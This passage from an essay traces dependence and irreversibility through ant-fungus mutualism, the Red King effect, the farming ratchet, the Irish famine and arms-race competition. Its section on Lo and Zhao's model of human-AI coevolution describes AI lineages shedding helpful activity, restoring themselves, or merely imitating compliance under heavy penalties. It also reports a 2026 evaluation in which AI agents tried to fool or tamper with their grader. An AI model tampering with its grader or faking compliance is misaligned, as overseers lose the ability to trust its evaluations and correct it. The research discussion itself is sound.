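Climate may explain how the fungi became dependent. In a rainforest, a garden fungus could keep exchanging genes with its wild relatives, which would tend to undo any adaptation to life with ants. Branstetter and colleagues reconstructed the probable habitats of ancestral ants from those of living species. They found that full domestication very likely happened in seasonally dry country, such as savannah, where the fungus could not have survived the dry season outside a humid nest. Biologists have collected wild members of the cultivated species only in the rainforests of Panama and Brazil. On this account, the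 ants carried the fungus into dry country, and it then evolved to suit the nest. The reconstruction shows where the change probably took place, but it is only indirect evidence of the cause.

### A crop that keeps out its rivals

Leaf-cutting ants, which evolved less than 20 million years ago, feed their fungus fresh leaves and live in colonies of up to millions of ants. Each colony grows a single strain, and a young queen takes some of it with her when she leaves to found a nest. In *Mutualistic fungi control crop diversity in fungus-growing ants* (2005), Michael Poulsen and Jacobus Boomsma investigated what keeps the strains apart by exposing fungus from one colony to fragments from neighbouring colonies. The fungi rejected the fragments, and the reaction was stronger the more the two strains differed genetically.

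Poulsen and Boomsma then tested the ants' droppings, which the ants use to manure new growth. When they put droppings from one colony on another colony's fungus, the fungus reacted much as it had to the foreign fragments. The compounds responsible come from fungus the ants have eaten, and they survive digestion. So when the ants manure their garden, they spread chemicals that stop any other strain from growing there. Schiøtt and Boomsma found in *Proteomics reveals synergy between biomass degrading enzymes and inorganic Fenton chemistry* that the fungus also makes about 85 per cent of the proteins in the droppings.

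The 2005 experiments show one fungus reacting against another, with the ants as carriers. They do not show that the fungus makes the ants turn rivals away. The ants also do some policing themselves. *Caste-specific symbiont policing by workers of Acromyrmex fungus-growing ants* (2009) reports that large workers in one species react more strongly than small ones to foreign fungus, and are probably the only workers able to stop it at the nest entrance. Together, the two mechanisms seem to work. *Monoculture of Leafcutter Ant Gardens* reports that DNA comparisons of gardens from two other species showed no sign of clearly different strains sharing a nest.

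The crop a colony already has thus limits which crops it can grow next. The fungus has no wants, so by Dennett's definition it does not control the ants. The ants have still lost an option, without any other party gaining control.

The experiments also do not show that the fungus benefits more than its host. Aanen explains that strains sharing a host compete, and that the traits that help a strain win often harm the host. A colony may well be better off with one strain. He describes an exception among damselfish, which tend gardens of algae on coral reefs. One species weeds out the algae it cannot digest, and the fastest-growing algae take over the cleared space. Those happen to be the ones it eats, so competition among the algae helps the fish.

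### Why the slower partner can gain more

In a mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species, the partner that evolves more slowly may gain more. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King effect*, studied mutualisms using evolutionary game theory, which models how inherited behaviours spread according to their success, and found that the slower species was likely to end up with the larger share. Between enemies, faster evolution is an advantage, because a predator that evolves too slowly will go hungry as its prey gets better at escaping (University of Washington, *In mutually beneficial relationship, slowest-evolving species gains upper hand*, 2002). Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

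A simplified game shows how this can happen. Two individuals, one from each species, can produce 10 units of food together. Each has inherited one of two behaviours. Modest types take 4 units and greedy types take 6. If both are greedy, the partnership fails and neither gets anything. If both are modest, they take 4 each and waste the other 2. A modest type always gets 4 units, while a greedy type gets 6 only when its partner is modest. Greedy types get more on average than modest ones as long as less than a third of the other species is greedy.

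Suppose that 60 per cent of each species is greedy at first. Greedy types do badly in both species, so their share falls by 10 percentage points per generation in the fast species but only 2 in the slow one.

| Generation | Greedy share, slow species | Greedy share, fast species | Average food for a greedy type, slow species | Average food for a greedy type, fast species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
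| 1 | 58% | 50% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 56% | 40% | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 54% | 30% | 4.2 | 2.8 |

By the third generation, greedy types in the slow species average 4.2 units, which is more than modest types get, so they begin to spread. Greedy types in the fast species still do badly and keep declining. In the end every member of the slow species takes 6 units and every member of the fast species takes 4. Both species were becoming more modest, but the fast one changed sooner, and after that modesty was no longer an advantage in the slow one.

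In a book chapter from the same year, Bergstrom and Lachmann compare this to bargaining with tied hands. A negotiator who cannot lower his demand leaves the other side to lower its own. The slow species' inability to adapt quickly has the same effect as a threat, although no organism in the game makes one. Bergstrom and Lachmann also found that population structure increases the slower species' advantage.

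The effect reverses if both species start out only 10 per cent greedy. Greed is then an advantage in both species and spreads, but it passes one third in the fast species first. At that point greed stops being an advantage in the slow species, and the fast species ends up with the 6 units. If greedy types took 8 units and modest types 2, greed would be an advantage until three quarters of the other species was greedy, so many more starting points would favour the fast species. Speed makes no difference if one species starts above the threshold and the other below it, because the greedier one keeps its advantage.

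These conditions make it hard to say what the Red King effect implies for farming. Wheat evolved far more than its growers did, so people might have got the better terms as the slower partner. But people are the faster partner if learning counts, because they can change their behaviour much faster than wheat can evolve. Applying the theory requires knowing which kind of change settled the terms and where each side started.

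### When one partner finds a substitute

The game also assumes that neither species can switch partners. Suppose instead that an ant colony could get 5 units by growing a different strain. Colonies would abandon a strain that left them only 4, and over time only strains that left them at least 5 would remain. Whether the ants could switch would matter more than how quickly either species evolved.

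Leaf-cutting ants did switch to a new fungus. The two main groups, *Atta* and *Acromyrmex*, now grow the same species, *Leucoagaricus gongylophorus*. Nygaard and colleagues found that this fungus is younger than the split between the two groups and descends from fungi that other ants grew, so the leaf-cutters must have adopted it as a replacement, less than 10 million years ago. They already could not live without fungus, but that did not protect the particular fungus they were growing from being replaced. Nygaard and colleagues suspect that the new crop, which has extra sets of chromosomes as many human crops do, was the main reason leaf-cutters became so successful.

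The replacement is consistent with Poulsen and Boomsma's experiments because a colony's crop is not fixed from the beginning. *Ephemeral windows of opportunity for horizontal transmission of fungal symbionts* (Poulsen, Fernández-Marín and colleagues, 2009) reports that mature colonies keep to a single strain by rejecting others. Young queens are more flexible. Poulsen told Scientist Live that a queen will adopt fungus from another nest and cultivate it in her own, and that this temporary switching is probably a safety net for the partnership. *Antagonistic Bacterial Interactions Help Shape Host-Symbiont Dynamics within the Fungus-Growing Ant-Microbe Mutualism* reports that partners change frequently over evolutionary time.

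One side can depend on a class of partners without depending on any particular member of it, as with the tools in Butler's thought experiment. A partner is safe from replacement only if the other side depends on that partner specifically.

### Evolutionary models of people and AI

Butler predicted in his 1863 letter that machines would treat people kindly because they would need people in order to exist. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, quote the prediction and build a mathematical model to find out when it would hold.

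Lo and Zhao summarise several earlier applications of evolutionary ideas to AI. In 1991 Farmer and Belin described early artificial life as living in symbiosis with the people who helped it reproduce, and warned that it could later become autonomous. In 2023 Hendrycks examined how competition among AI developers can favour systems that preserve themselves and acquire resources. In a 2026 theory of human-AI mutualism, Chakraborty treats people and AI as two populations that affect each other's growth, and asks whether they reach a stable balance. The earlier simulations of people and crops had a similar structure. But a balance that is good for both may not last if AI systems that help people lose out to systems that do not, and Lo and Zhao concentrate on this competition.

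Lo and Zhao's model divides AI systems into lineages, such as families of models that share software and training methods. Each lineage devotes some of its activity, which they call "aligned", to helping people. This takes resources that the lineage could have used to copy itself. From time to time a failure hits every copy in a lineage at once, because they all run on the same software or hardware. People then restore some of the copies, preferring those that have helped them. Helping people therefore works like insurance for a lineage, slowing its growth slightly in ordinary times but improving its chances of being restored after a failure.

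If people offer restoration but no other reward, and tend to favour helpful systems, then competition favours a lineage whose share of aligned activity is

$$f = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{1-s}{2s-1} - \frac{1-p}{2s-1}\cdot\frac{h_A}{h_H}$$

Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and deployment, and *c* is the fraction of its resources that a system uses to help. *s* is how accurately people direct restoration to helpful systems, where 0.5 means they make no distinction and 1 means they make no mistakes. *h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub> is a lineage's ability to restore itself divided by people's ability to restore it. When the formula gives a negative number, competition favours not helping at all.

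Suppose a shared failure occurs in 2 per cent of cycles and helping uses a tenth of a system's resources. If people never make mistakes and the lineage cannot restore itself, the favoured share is 20 per cent. If people are right 90 per cent of the time, the share falls to about 8 per cent, and it is zero if they are right less than roughly 86 per cent of the time. Even if people never make mistakes, the share reaches zero once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can. So under these settings, Butler's kindness would disappear long before machines stopped needing people.

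Dependence on people in general gives no AI lineage an advantage over its rivals. A lineage gains an advantage by helping people only if they accurately direct their rewards to that lineage. If helpful systems make people healthier and richer, and people then build more AI of every kind, the unhelpful lineages benefit equally without having helped. Similarly, the leaf-cutter ants' need for fungus did not help their old fungus against a rival.

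Lo and Zhao identify several ways the incentive to help could disappear. An AI lineage could put resources into restoring itself. Once that protected it better than aligned activity did for the same effort, competition would favour dropping aligned activity completely. The number of AI systems could also outgrow people's capacity to restore them, leaving less for each. And people could stop checking which systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and those who don't check still share the benefits.

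In the model, even when competition favours some aligned activity, there may be too little of it for people to survive. One set of 1,000 simulations differed only in the random timing of failures. In 52 per cent of them, aligned activity rose within ten human generations to the level that sustained human growth. When AI systems could not restore themselves at all, a decline in the human population also weakened the AI population, so AI never drove people to extinction. The fungi that cannot digest wood are in a similar position, since they would not outlast the ants that feed them.

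People could restrict the copying of systems they judge unhelpful. Lo and Zhao find that moderate penalties can favour real compliance, but very heavy ones can favour systems that only appear to comply, because honest systems are sometimes penalised by mistake while a good enough imitation avoids all penalties. In their example, the penalty favours real compliance only if it removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's copies. They cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. This shows that an evaluation can reward the wrong behaviour, but it does not show that such behaviour has spread by evolution.

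Lo and Zhao acknowledge several limits to their model. They present its thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of most of the quantities. They mostly assume that AI behaviour adjusts at once to whatever competition favours, though in some of their simulations it took dozens of human generations. They also assume the effects of AI on human population growth instead of deriving them from an account of the economy. The model covers only how AI systems behave, so it leaves out systems that foresee the pressures on them and try to influence the institutions that judge them.

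Lo and Zhao's account of people seems weaker than their account of AI. They treat people who check AI systems and people who don't as separate hereditary types, and the checkers can die out because they reproduce more slowly. Yet they estimate that 25 to 120 AI generations pass in one human generation, and people can change how they check AI systems many times in that period. A government can also tax everyone to pay for the checking, the usual remedy when people would rather leave a cost to others. Lo and Zhao accept that institutions could change their results. The free-rider problem is more plausible among companies or countries, each of which might prefer that another pay.

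One important principle from the biology of ants and fungi also applies to AI. A partner's need for people protects them only while the partner has no substitute for them and they can direct their help to those who treat them well. This applies whether the partner is an AI system or a company that uses AI, and it matters more once machines can do the work of the people who run them.

The comparison is much less reliable for how AI systems acquire their traits. Ants stopped making arginine without any ant deciding that they should, whereas AI developers choose which models to train, copy and retire. This is closer to the deliberate breeding of short wheat than to the accidental selection of ears that did not shatter. Deliberate choice can still produce bad results, because a developer may select for whatever sells, and competitors may push it towards systems it would not otherwise have chosen.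 Even then, the outcome depends not only on which systems copy themselves best but also on customers, investors and regulators, who can change what they reward.

People can also plan, which weakens any argument from the Red King effect that they will get the larger share because they evolve much more slowly than AI systems change. The slow species wins in the game because it cannot give way in time, whereas a government or company can give way to a supplier in an afternoon. It can also prepare a substitute before it needs one, keep staff who can work without the system, or refuse a contract that would leave it with no alternative. The ants could do none of this when they moved into dry country with their crop.

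## Why growing populations could not return to foraging

Unlike leaf-cutting ants, which could not abandon fungus farming partly because their bodies had changed, early farmers could still live on wild food, and many went on hunting and gathering. But farming feeds more people from the same land than foraging does, and once the population has grown, the land cannot support everyone without crops. Scholars call this a ratchet, after the wheel that turns in only one direction.

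### How the ratchet works

Suppose a valley can feed 100 people by foraging or 400 by farming. At first, 100 foragers live there and their numbers hold steady. When they take up farming, they produce far more food than they need, so more of their children survive. As the population grows, each family has less land and a smaller surplus. By the time there are 400 people, the surplus is gone, and parents can again raise only enough children to replace themselves. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year, this would take about 140 years, so nobody alive at the end would remember the valley with 100 people.

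If all 400 people went back to foraging at once, 300 of them would have to leave or die. In principle they could return gradually. If each generation were a fifth smaller than the last, the population would fall to about 105 in six generations without anyone starving. But every family would have to keep to the plan, and any family that had more children and fed them from its fields would offset some of the reduction its neighbours had made.

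People also lose the option of returning little by little. Suppose all the land is equally good and people farm only part of it. The smallest share they must farm to feed a population of *N* is

$$x = \frac{N-100}{300}$$

A population of 100 does not need to farm any of the valley and can drop the crop whenever it likes. With 130 people, it has to farm a tenth of the valley, with 250 half of it, and with 400 all of it. Above 100 people, a single family can still return to foraging if it finds unused land elsewhere, but the population as a whole cannot.

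In *Why did the First Farmers Toil?*, Weisdorf (2008) built an economic model of this process to explain why farmers might have ended up working longer than foragers. People in the model want as many surviving children as they can feed with what is left after meeting their own food needs, which increase with physical work. Farming requires a fixed amount of labour, such as clearing and planting, before it produces anything. People take it up once it yields more calories than the work burns, and their numbers grow until each adult can again raise exactly one child. Farmers then have to do the fixed work plus some extra work to replace the calories it burns. In the model, their long-run working hours do not depend on how productive the crop is, because a better crop only leads to more people.

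Weisdorf calls the outcome an "irreversible trap" and compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off. The result depends on his assumption that people care about family size above all. If they valued leisure more, they might turn down farming even when it was more productive, and take it up only when a worse climate or immigration left them short of food.

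### The luxury trap

The American scientist Jared Diamond had already made a popular version of this argument in a 1987 magazine essay, "The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race". He argued that as foraging bands slowly grew at the end of the last ice age, they had to choose between limiting their numbers and producing more food. They chose to produce more food, and their populations then outgrew the supply. Diamond thought this made most people's lives worse.

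In *Sapiens*, Harari calls his version of this argument the luxury trap. He argues that luxuries tend to become necessities and then create new obligations. People who sowed a little more wheat expected an easier life. But settled women could have children more often, and the children ate the extra wheat. The drawbacks built up over so many generations that nobody remembered living differently. Harari adds that if a village had grown from 100 people to 110, no ten people would have volunteered to starve so the others could return to the old life.

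In Diamond's account, population growth pushed people into farming, while in Harari's, most of the growth came afterwards. Weisdorf compared published estimates of world population and found much faster growth after farming began, which supports Harari's account. But estimates for periods so long ago are very rough, and they also show growth speeding up somewhat before farming.

Both writers also claim that farming made life worse, but the ratchet does not depend on this. If the 400 farmers in the valley lived longer and ate better than the 100 foragers had, they would be just as unable to go back, though they would have less reason to want to.

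### Whether early farmers were worse off

In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, the economist Samuel Bowles (2011) compared how much food people got from an hour of farming and an hour of foraging. Nobody can measure how long farmers worked in 9000 BC, so he used records of recent foragers and of recent farmers who worked with hand tools and had plenty of land. He excluded anyone who used motors or guns.

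He counted more than the hours spent in the field. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of field work produces a kilogram of grain with 2,400 edible kilocalories. If a quarter of each harvest is saved for seed or spoils in storage, each kilogram left to eat takes an hour and 20 minutes of field work. If husking and grinding it take another 40 minutes, the return is 1,200 kilocalories an hour, half the original figure.

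On this basis, Bowles estimated that growing cereals yielded an average of 1,041 kilocalories an hour, about 63 per cent of the 1,662 from foraging. The percentage fell to 58 or 59 when he allowed for the wait between sowing and eating and for the risk of a bad year.

Most of the biases that Bowles lists would make early farming look more productive than it was. Recent farmers have metal tools and much improved crops. About 46 per cent of a wild einkorn harvest is edible, compared with 76 per cent for the modern crop. Recent foragers often live on poor land because farmers took the best. But Bowles's foraging average comes from only a few cases, which vary widely. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance was below 0.5 per cent in one statistical test and nearly 8 per cent in another. There is fairly good evidence that early farming was no more productive per hour than foraging,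 but weaker evidence that it was much less productive.

Bowles points out that planting a small plot could be worthwhile even if farming was worse than foraging on average, because a forager would give up only her least productive hour of foraging. This does not explain why people went on to farm full-time, since they would then have given up their most productive hours too. Bowles suggests that farming spread because settled people could raise more children, and perhaps because larger groups could take over their neighbours' land.

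The evidence that foragers had plenty of leisure is more doubtful. Weisdorf relies on a 1960s study by the anthropologist Richard Lee, who reported that adults among the Dobe Bushmen in southern Africa worked 12 to 19 hours a week. That figure covered only time spent getting food. When Lee later added making tools and doing housework, including preparing food, the total came to a little over 40 hours. The original figure also came from one camp over about four weeks. In a 2000 review, the anthropologist David Kaplan raised these problems and cited evidence of hunger and high infant mortality among the same people. Even the later studies that Weisdorf cites as support found only that foragers rarely worked more than six hours a day, which could mean up to 42 hours a week.

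Skeletons are the main evidence about health. Stress marks on bones and teeth, and adult height, give clues to malnutrition and disease, as Alt, Al-Ahmad and Woelber (2022) explain in *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution*. In many regions the first farmers were shorter than earlier foragers and had more stress marks. Diamond cited a site in Illinois where life expectancy at birth seemed to fall from 26 years to 19 after people took up intensive maize farming. But poor health does not necessarily mean poor harvests. Bowles noted in New Scientist (2011) that farmers may have been sick because they lived close to one another and to their animals.

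"The Osteological Paradox", a 1992 paper by James Wood and colleagues, challenged the usual interpretation of such skeletons. Grooves in tooth enamel form when a child stops growing for a time and then recovers. A child who dies quickly leaves teeth without grooves, so a cemetery with more grooved teeth may contain more people who survived a childhood crisis. Ages at death can also mislead, because a growing population has many children and its cemetery will contain many young skeletons even if no child's chances of survival have changed. Part of the apparent fall in life expectancy in Illinois could therefore reflect more births. This does not prove that early farmers were healthy. It also explains the fall in adult height less well, though migration can change a population's average height too.

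### When people could still turn back

For thousands of years, people who grew or tended crops also lived largely on wild food. About 14,000 years ago in Syria, harvesting wild cereals with sickles was a minor part of a varied system of gathering plants, according to *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)*. Bowles cites evidence that domesticating rice in China took as long as 5,000 years, and notes that many populations grew some food for long periods without coming to rely on it. Many generations could therefore have given up their crops with little hardship, which is a strong objection to any account in which the first sowing committed people to farming.

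Lenton and Scheffer (2024), in *Spread of the cycles*, use two thresholds of population density to explain how farming could have been reversible at first and irreversible later. When few people live in an area, an hour of foraging brings in more food than an hour of farming. As the population grows, foragers compete for the same plants and animals and get less for each hour of work, while farmers who can clear new land still get about the same. At the first threshold, it becomes worthwhile to farm a little. People can stop if their numbers fall or wild food becomes more plentiful, and some historical societies did go from farming back to foraging.

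The second threshold is the largest population the surrounding land can support by foraging, which is 100 people in the imagined valley. Lenton and Scheffer list several feedback loops that could push a population past it. Settled families can have children closer together, and the children can work in the fields, which raises output and supports more children. Larger populations also tend to produce more inventions. Irrigation, terraces and manure later increase the number of people farming can feed. If irrigation doubled the valley's capacity from 400 to 800 and the population grew to 800, even going back to farming without irrigation would leave 400 people without food.

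This sequence fits the long period of mixed farming and foraging, but it is untested. Lenton and Scheffer took the thresholds from an earlier model and present their diagrams as a way to organise existing hypotheses rather than to choose between them.

Some farming societies may never have passed the second threshold. *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* (Freeman, 2016) compared 61 small farming societies with 339 foraging ones. Farming societies generally used less land than foraging societies of the same size. The Tiv of central Africa lived about 18 times as densely as any foragers on record, but some other farming societies lived no more densely than some foragers. If their land was as rich in wild food as those foragers' land, these farmers could in principle have given up their crops.

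Brown describes the move from gathering to farming as a series of small steps, each of which gave people more control over their plant food or made it more secure. People could therefore gain more control over their food supply even as giving up farming became harder. A farmer who could water a field and choose its seed had more control over her next meal than a forager in a bad season, but she also had more neighbours who would starve without farming.

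### When farming populations fell

Populations can also shrink, so farmers could return to foraging if their numbers fell far enough. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, looked for changes in population before and after farming reached 24 regions of central and north-western Europe. In 101 cemeteries, they measured the proportion of skeletons aged 5 to 19 among those aged 5 or over. A high proportion suggests a high birth rate. The median rose from about 16 per cent before farming to 27 per cent after it. They also added up 8,023 radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites, on the assumption that periods with more dated sites had more people. The two measures rose and fell together.

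The researchers estimated that farming settlements held two to eight times as many people as foraging ones. They based this range on the sizes of communities in recorded societies and on the areas of ancient and recent settlements. They then used it to give farming sites more weight in their radiocarbon totals. The range compares how many people lived at each site, which is only a rough guide to how many the surrounding land could feed.

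On average, the population grew for about 420 years after farming arrived and then declined for about 840. The same pattern appeared in different regions at different times, and earlier research had found little connection with changes in climate. Only the radiocarbon dates showed the decline clearly, because the dip in the cemetery evidence was too small to rule out chance.

The declines averaged 20.1 per cent over 840 years, although Downey and colleagues call them catastrophic. That is less than 2 per cent in a lifetime of 60 years, though an average can hide sudden local disasters. A loss of a fifth would have been far too small to undo a fourfold increase. It would leave 320 of the valley's 400 farmers, on land that could feed 100 foragers. Even a loss of 60 per cent, the upper end of the estimates that Downey and colleagues quote for the Black Death, would leave 160. If farming had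 only doubled the population to 200, however, the same loss would leave 80 people, who could all live by foraging.

Britain provides the best-known case of an apparent retreat from cereals. In *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, Stevens and Fuller (2012) used more than 700 radiocarbon dates from crops and edible wild plants. They concluded that cereal growing arrived in about 4000 BC but did not last. Between 3300 and 1500 BC people lived mainly by herding, and crops became important again only in the Middle Bronze Age. Stevens and Fuller link the change to a fall in population, which they think was triggered by a worsening climate.

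Other evidence supports a decline in cereals for at least part of that time. Armit and Reich (2021), in *The return of the Beaker Folk?*, point to little tooth decay, chemical signs in bones of a diet with more animal protein, the return of woodland and a scarcity of settlements. They find little sign of crop growing between about 2900 and 2450 BC, but caution that nobody had corrected the totals of dated grain for irregularities in radiocarbon dating. Bishop (2015), in *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, tested the claim against plant remains from Scotland. She argues that the importance of crops probably varied between regions and even between places, so a single account of the British Isles may be wrong.

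Even if Stevens and Fuller are right, people in Britain did not go back to foraging. They switched from crops to cattle, which are also domesticated and need people's care. Herding usually feeds fewer people than growing cereals on the same land, so the switch would have been much easier once the population had fallen.

This makes it hard to tell whether people chose to give up cereals. It was a choice only if they could have kept growing them. In a collapse, failing harvests, disease or war take away that option, and the survivors live on what is left. Charred grain can show when people stopped growing cereals, but not why. Armit and Reich mention exhausted soils, climate and new diseases as possible causes of the population decline, all of which suggest a collapse. But some communities may have preferred cattle while their fields still gave good harvests, and the local differences Bishop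 describes are compatible with both explanations.

A tomb north of Paris contains evidence of a more complete break. In *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*, Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues (2026) recovered usable DNA from 132 people buried at Bury in two periods, separated by a gap around 3000 BC. They found no relatives across the gap, and their simulations of a single continuous population did not match the DNA. Most of the later group's ancestry was from Iberia, and the group probably arrived from the south. Pollen from the region shows forest growing back between 2900 and 2500 BC, as it would if people had abandoned fields and pastures.

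It is uncertain why the earlier farming population largely disappeared. An unusually large number of young people died in the first period, and Seersholm and colleagues found plague in three of the 74 genomes from that time. That is too few to show that an epidemic ended the community, although victims may have been buried elsewhere or not at all. Whatever the cause, the newcomers who took over the community's land and tomb also came from farming peoples.

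### Ireland, 1845 to 1852

Written records document a much later failure in detail. In Ireland an acre of potatoes could feed at least twice as many people as an acre of grain, and potatoes grew well in poor, wet soil. The population had grown to 8.2 million by the 1841 census. Historians disagree about how much of this growth the potato caused, but by then about a third of the people ate little else. Many of them rented plots too small to feed a family on any other crop.

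The poor relied heavily on a single high-yielding potato variety called the Lumper. Farmers grow potatoes from pieces of tuber rather than from seed, so Lumper plants were almost genetically identical, and they had very little resistance to potato blight. The disease reached Ireland in 1845 and destroyed at least a third of that year's crop and nearly all of the next. The 1847 harvest was healthy but very small, because people had few potatoes left to plant, and the blight returned in 1848.

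About a million people died, mostly from diseases that spread among the hungry and displaced, and more than a million emigrated. By 1851 Ireland's population had fallen to 6.6 million, a fifth lower than ten years earlier. Downey and colleagues found a decline of about the same proportion spread over 840 years.

The blight alone does not explain why so many people died in Ireland. It also struck Belgium, the Netherlands, Prussia and Scotland, where far fewer people died, partly because fewer people there lived on potatoes alone. Ireland was then part of the United Kingdom, and the government in London made the disaster worse. Robert Peel's government bought American maize in 1845 and sold it cheaply to hold down food prices. Lord John Russell's government, which took office in the summer of 1846, at first left the food supply mainly to private merchants and offered the hungry work on public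 projects, for wages that often could not buy enough food.

In the summer of 1847 government soup kitchens fed about three million people a day. The government then closed them and made local taxpayers in Ireland responsible for relief, although many districts were already bankrupt. A new law denied relief to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre, so tenants had to give up their land to eat. Landlords evicted many others.

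Ireland continued to export grain during the famine, and the government's refusal to stop the exports still causes anger. A ban would probably have helped in the winter of 1846, before large shipments of maize arrived, but the exports were much smaller than the loss of potatoes. The soup kitchens are better evidence that the government could have prevented many of the deaths, because it fed three million people through them and then stopped years before the famine ended.

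Emigration and later marriage continued to reduce Ireland's population after the famine. By 1911 it was about 4.4 million, little more than half the figure for 1841, and those who remained relied much less on potatoes. Ireland could shrink this far without a second famine on the same scale because its emigrants could live on the farmland and wages of Britain and North America, whereas the 300 surplus people in the imagined valley had nowhere to go.

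## How rivalry between groups makes refusal costly

The farmers in the imagined valley cannot return to foraging because there are too many of them. Foragers in the next valley are few enough to keep foraging, but the farmers outnumber them four to one and may want more land, so the foragers are not entirely free to refuse farming. Competition like this can push a group into using a technology it does not want. It can even spread a technology that every group would prefer nobody had.

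### Why both sides adopt

Suppose two neighbouring groups, East and West, each have 10 units of wealth. A new weapon costs 3 units to make and maintain. A group that has it can seize 6 units from a neighbour that does not, but if both have it, neither can seize anything.

| | West refuses | West adopts |
|---|---|---|
| East refuses | East 10, West 10 | East 4, West 13 |
| East adopts | East 13, West 4 | East 7, West 7 |

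Both groups would rather keep 10 units each without the weapon than 7 units each with it. But if West refuses it, East gets 13 units by adopting it and 10 by refusing. If West adopts it, East gets 7 by adopting and 4 by refusing. East is 3 units better off with the weapon in either case, and so is West. Both therefore adopt it and end up poorer than if both had refused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Weisdorf saw in early farming, with whole groups as the players.

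The weapon is also hard to give up, because a group that does so alone falls from 7 units to 4. If both groups gave it up together, each would gain 3 units.

A promise to refuse does not change these numbers, so East still gains 3 units by breaking it. Suppose instead that both groups let in inspectors, and that a group caught with the weapon is fined 5 units. If the inspectors catch 80 per cent of cheats, the average fine for cheating is 4 units, which is more than the 3 units gained, so refusing is the better choice whatever the neighbour does. If they catch only half, the average fine is 2.5 units and a group still gains by cheating.

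Inspection can help even if nobody can collect a fine. Suppose East will build the weapon only if it discovers that West is building one. If East finds out in time, West gets 7 units by cheating instead of 13. Cheating leaves West worse off on average if East has a better than even chance of finding out in time. But this arrangement only preserves restraint that already exists. If both groups have the weapon, neither will want to give it up first.

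### Dafoe's mechanism for technological determinism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, argued in 2015 that military and economic competition could explain how technological determinism works. In his account, societies combine tools, laws and working practices in many ways. When a combination makes one society richer or stronger in war, its rivals have to copy it, find something as good, or risk losing out. Over time, this limits the paths that societies can take, whatever their members would have preferred.

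Dafoe thinks that whether determinism holds depends mainly on scale. Competition may leave few options over centuries and across continents, but over a decade in one city, people's money, votes and tastes can matter far more, and the theory of the social shaping of technology may describe events better. He regards his argument as a special case of a broader theory in which technologies spread through many kinds of selection, including selection by people's preferences.

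The argument also holds only if competition is strong enough to make refusal worse than adoption. If the weapon let a group seize only 2 units instead of 6, adopting it alone would leave East with 9 units, less than the 10 it already had. If West had the weapon, East would still do better to refuse, keeping 8 units rather than 7. So competition favours only those new technologies whose advantage over a rival is greater than what a group gives up to adopt them.

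This theory is easy to misuse in hindsight, because any technology that spread can be made to look inevitable. A fair test has to include what happened to groups that refused the technology or delayed adopting it.

### Farmers and foragers in Europe

Foragers lived in much of Europe when farming arrived from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey. If refusing to farm put them at a disadvantage, they should either have started farming or been displaced by people who farmed. Ancient DNA helps distinguish these outcomes because early Anatolian farmers and European foragers had different ancestry.

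*Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C predicts levels of genetic admixture among European early farmers* (Silva and Vander Linden, 2017) compared this genetic evidence with 14,535 radiocarbon dates from Europe and the Near East. For each region, the study used the dates from before farming to estimate how the foraging population was growing, then checked whether the number of dates rose above that trend when farming arrived. Farming spread in bursts separated by long pauses, and its effects varied greatly from place to place.

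In the Balkans, the number of radiocarbon dates rose steeply between about 6000 and 5600 BC. Incoming farmers largely replaced the local foragers, who survived mainly in places like the Iron Gates on the Danube. Farmers then spread across central Europe from western Ukraine to the Paris basin, and again mixed very little with the last foragers. In the western Mediterranean, fewer farmers arrived and more foragers already lived there. Farming caused no clear jump in population, and DNA from Iberia shows that the two groups mixed a great deal.

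The advance of farming stopped for nearly a thousand years before it reached southern Scandinavia, Britain and Ireland. Foragers in northern Europe were in regular contact with farmers to the south during this time, so they probably knew about crops and livestock long before they depended on them. Silva and Vander Linden found no unusual population growth in northern Europe or southern Scandinavia when farming arrived, and concluded that local foragers had adopted it with the help of a few migrants. But in 2024 Morten Allentoft and colleagues reported, from 100 ancient genomes, that people of farming ancestry had rapidly replaced the foragers in Denmark about 5,900 years ago.

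These results support Dafoe's argument on a large scale, since farming eventually took over nearly everywhere it could grow food. They also show that some foragers kept their way of life for a thousand years, or about 40 generations, so the choice they faced was not urgent.

DNA cannot show how the farmers replaced the foragers. Violence is one possibility, but faster growth could have produced much the same result. If two groups start at the same size and only one grows, by 1 per cent a year, it will be about seven times as large as the other after 200 years. There also seem to have been few foragers in the Balkans and central Europe to begin with, so farmers may have settled land that was almost empty.

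If Bowles is right that early farming yielded less food per hour than foraging, some early farmers might have been glad to see everyone give it up. But they may also have valued larger families and stored grain, so perhaps not every group wished that nobody farmed. In either case, foragers would have been at a disadvantage when competing with farmers.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Firearms fit the example of East and West better, and Japan is the best-known case of a country that supposedly gave them up. Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, told the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Japanese gunsmiths had copied and improved European guns in the sixteenth century, and by 1575 guns had proved superior to swords. According to Kirkus Reviews, Perrin argued that after 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for more than two centuries, until Commodore Matthew Perry arrived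 with an American fleet.

Perrin thought this proved that a country could reverse technological progress. He also thought it proved that people could live prosperous and civilised lives without economic growth. The historian Richard Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the book but could not see how the events proved that.

Japanese historians have a more basic objection, that Japan never gave up its guns. Enomoto (2018) summarises their work in *Giving Up the Gun?* In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who was unifying Japan, ordered villagers to hand over their swords, bows, spears and firearms. But in practice his officials mostly cared about stopping villagers from carrying swords, which marked out the warrior class. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to drive animals off their crops.

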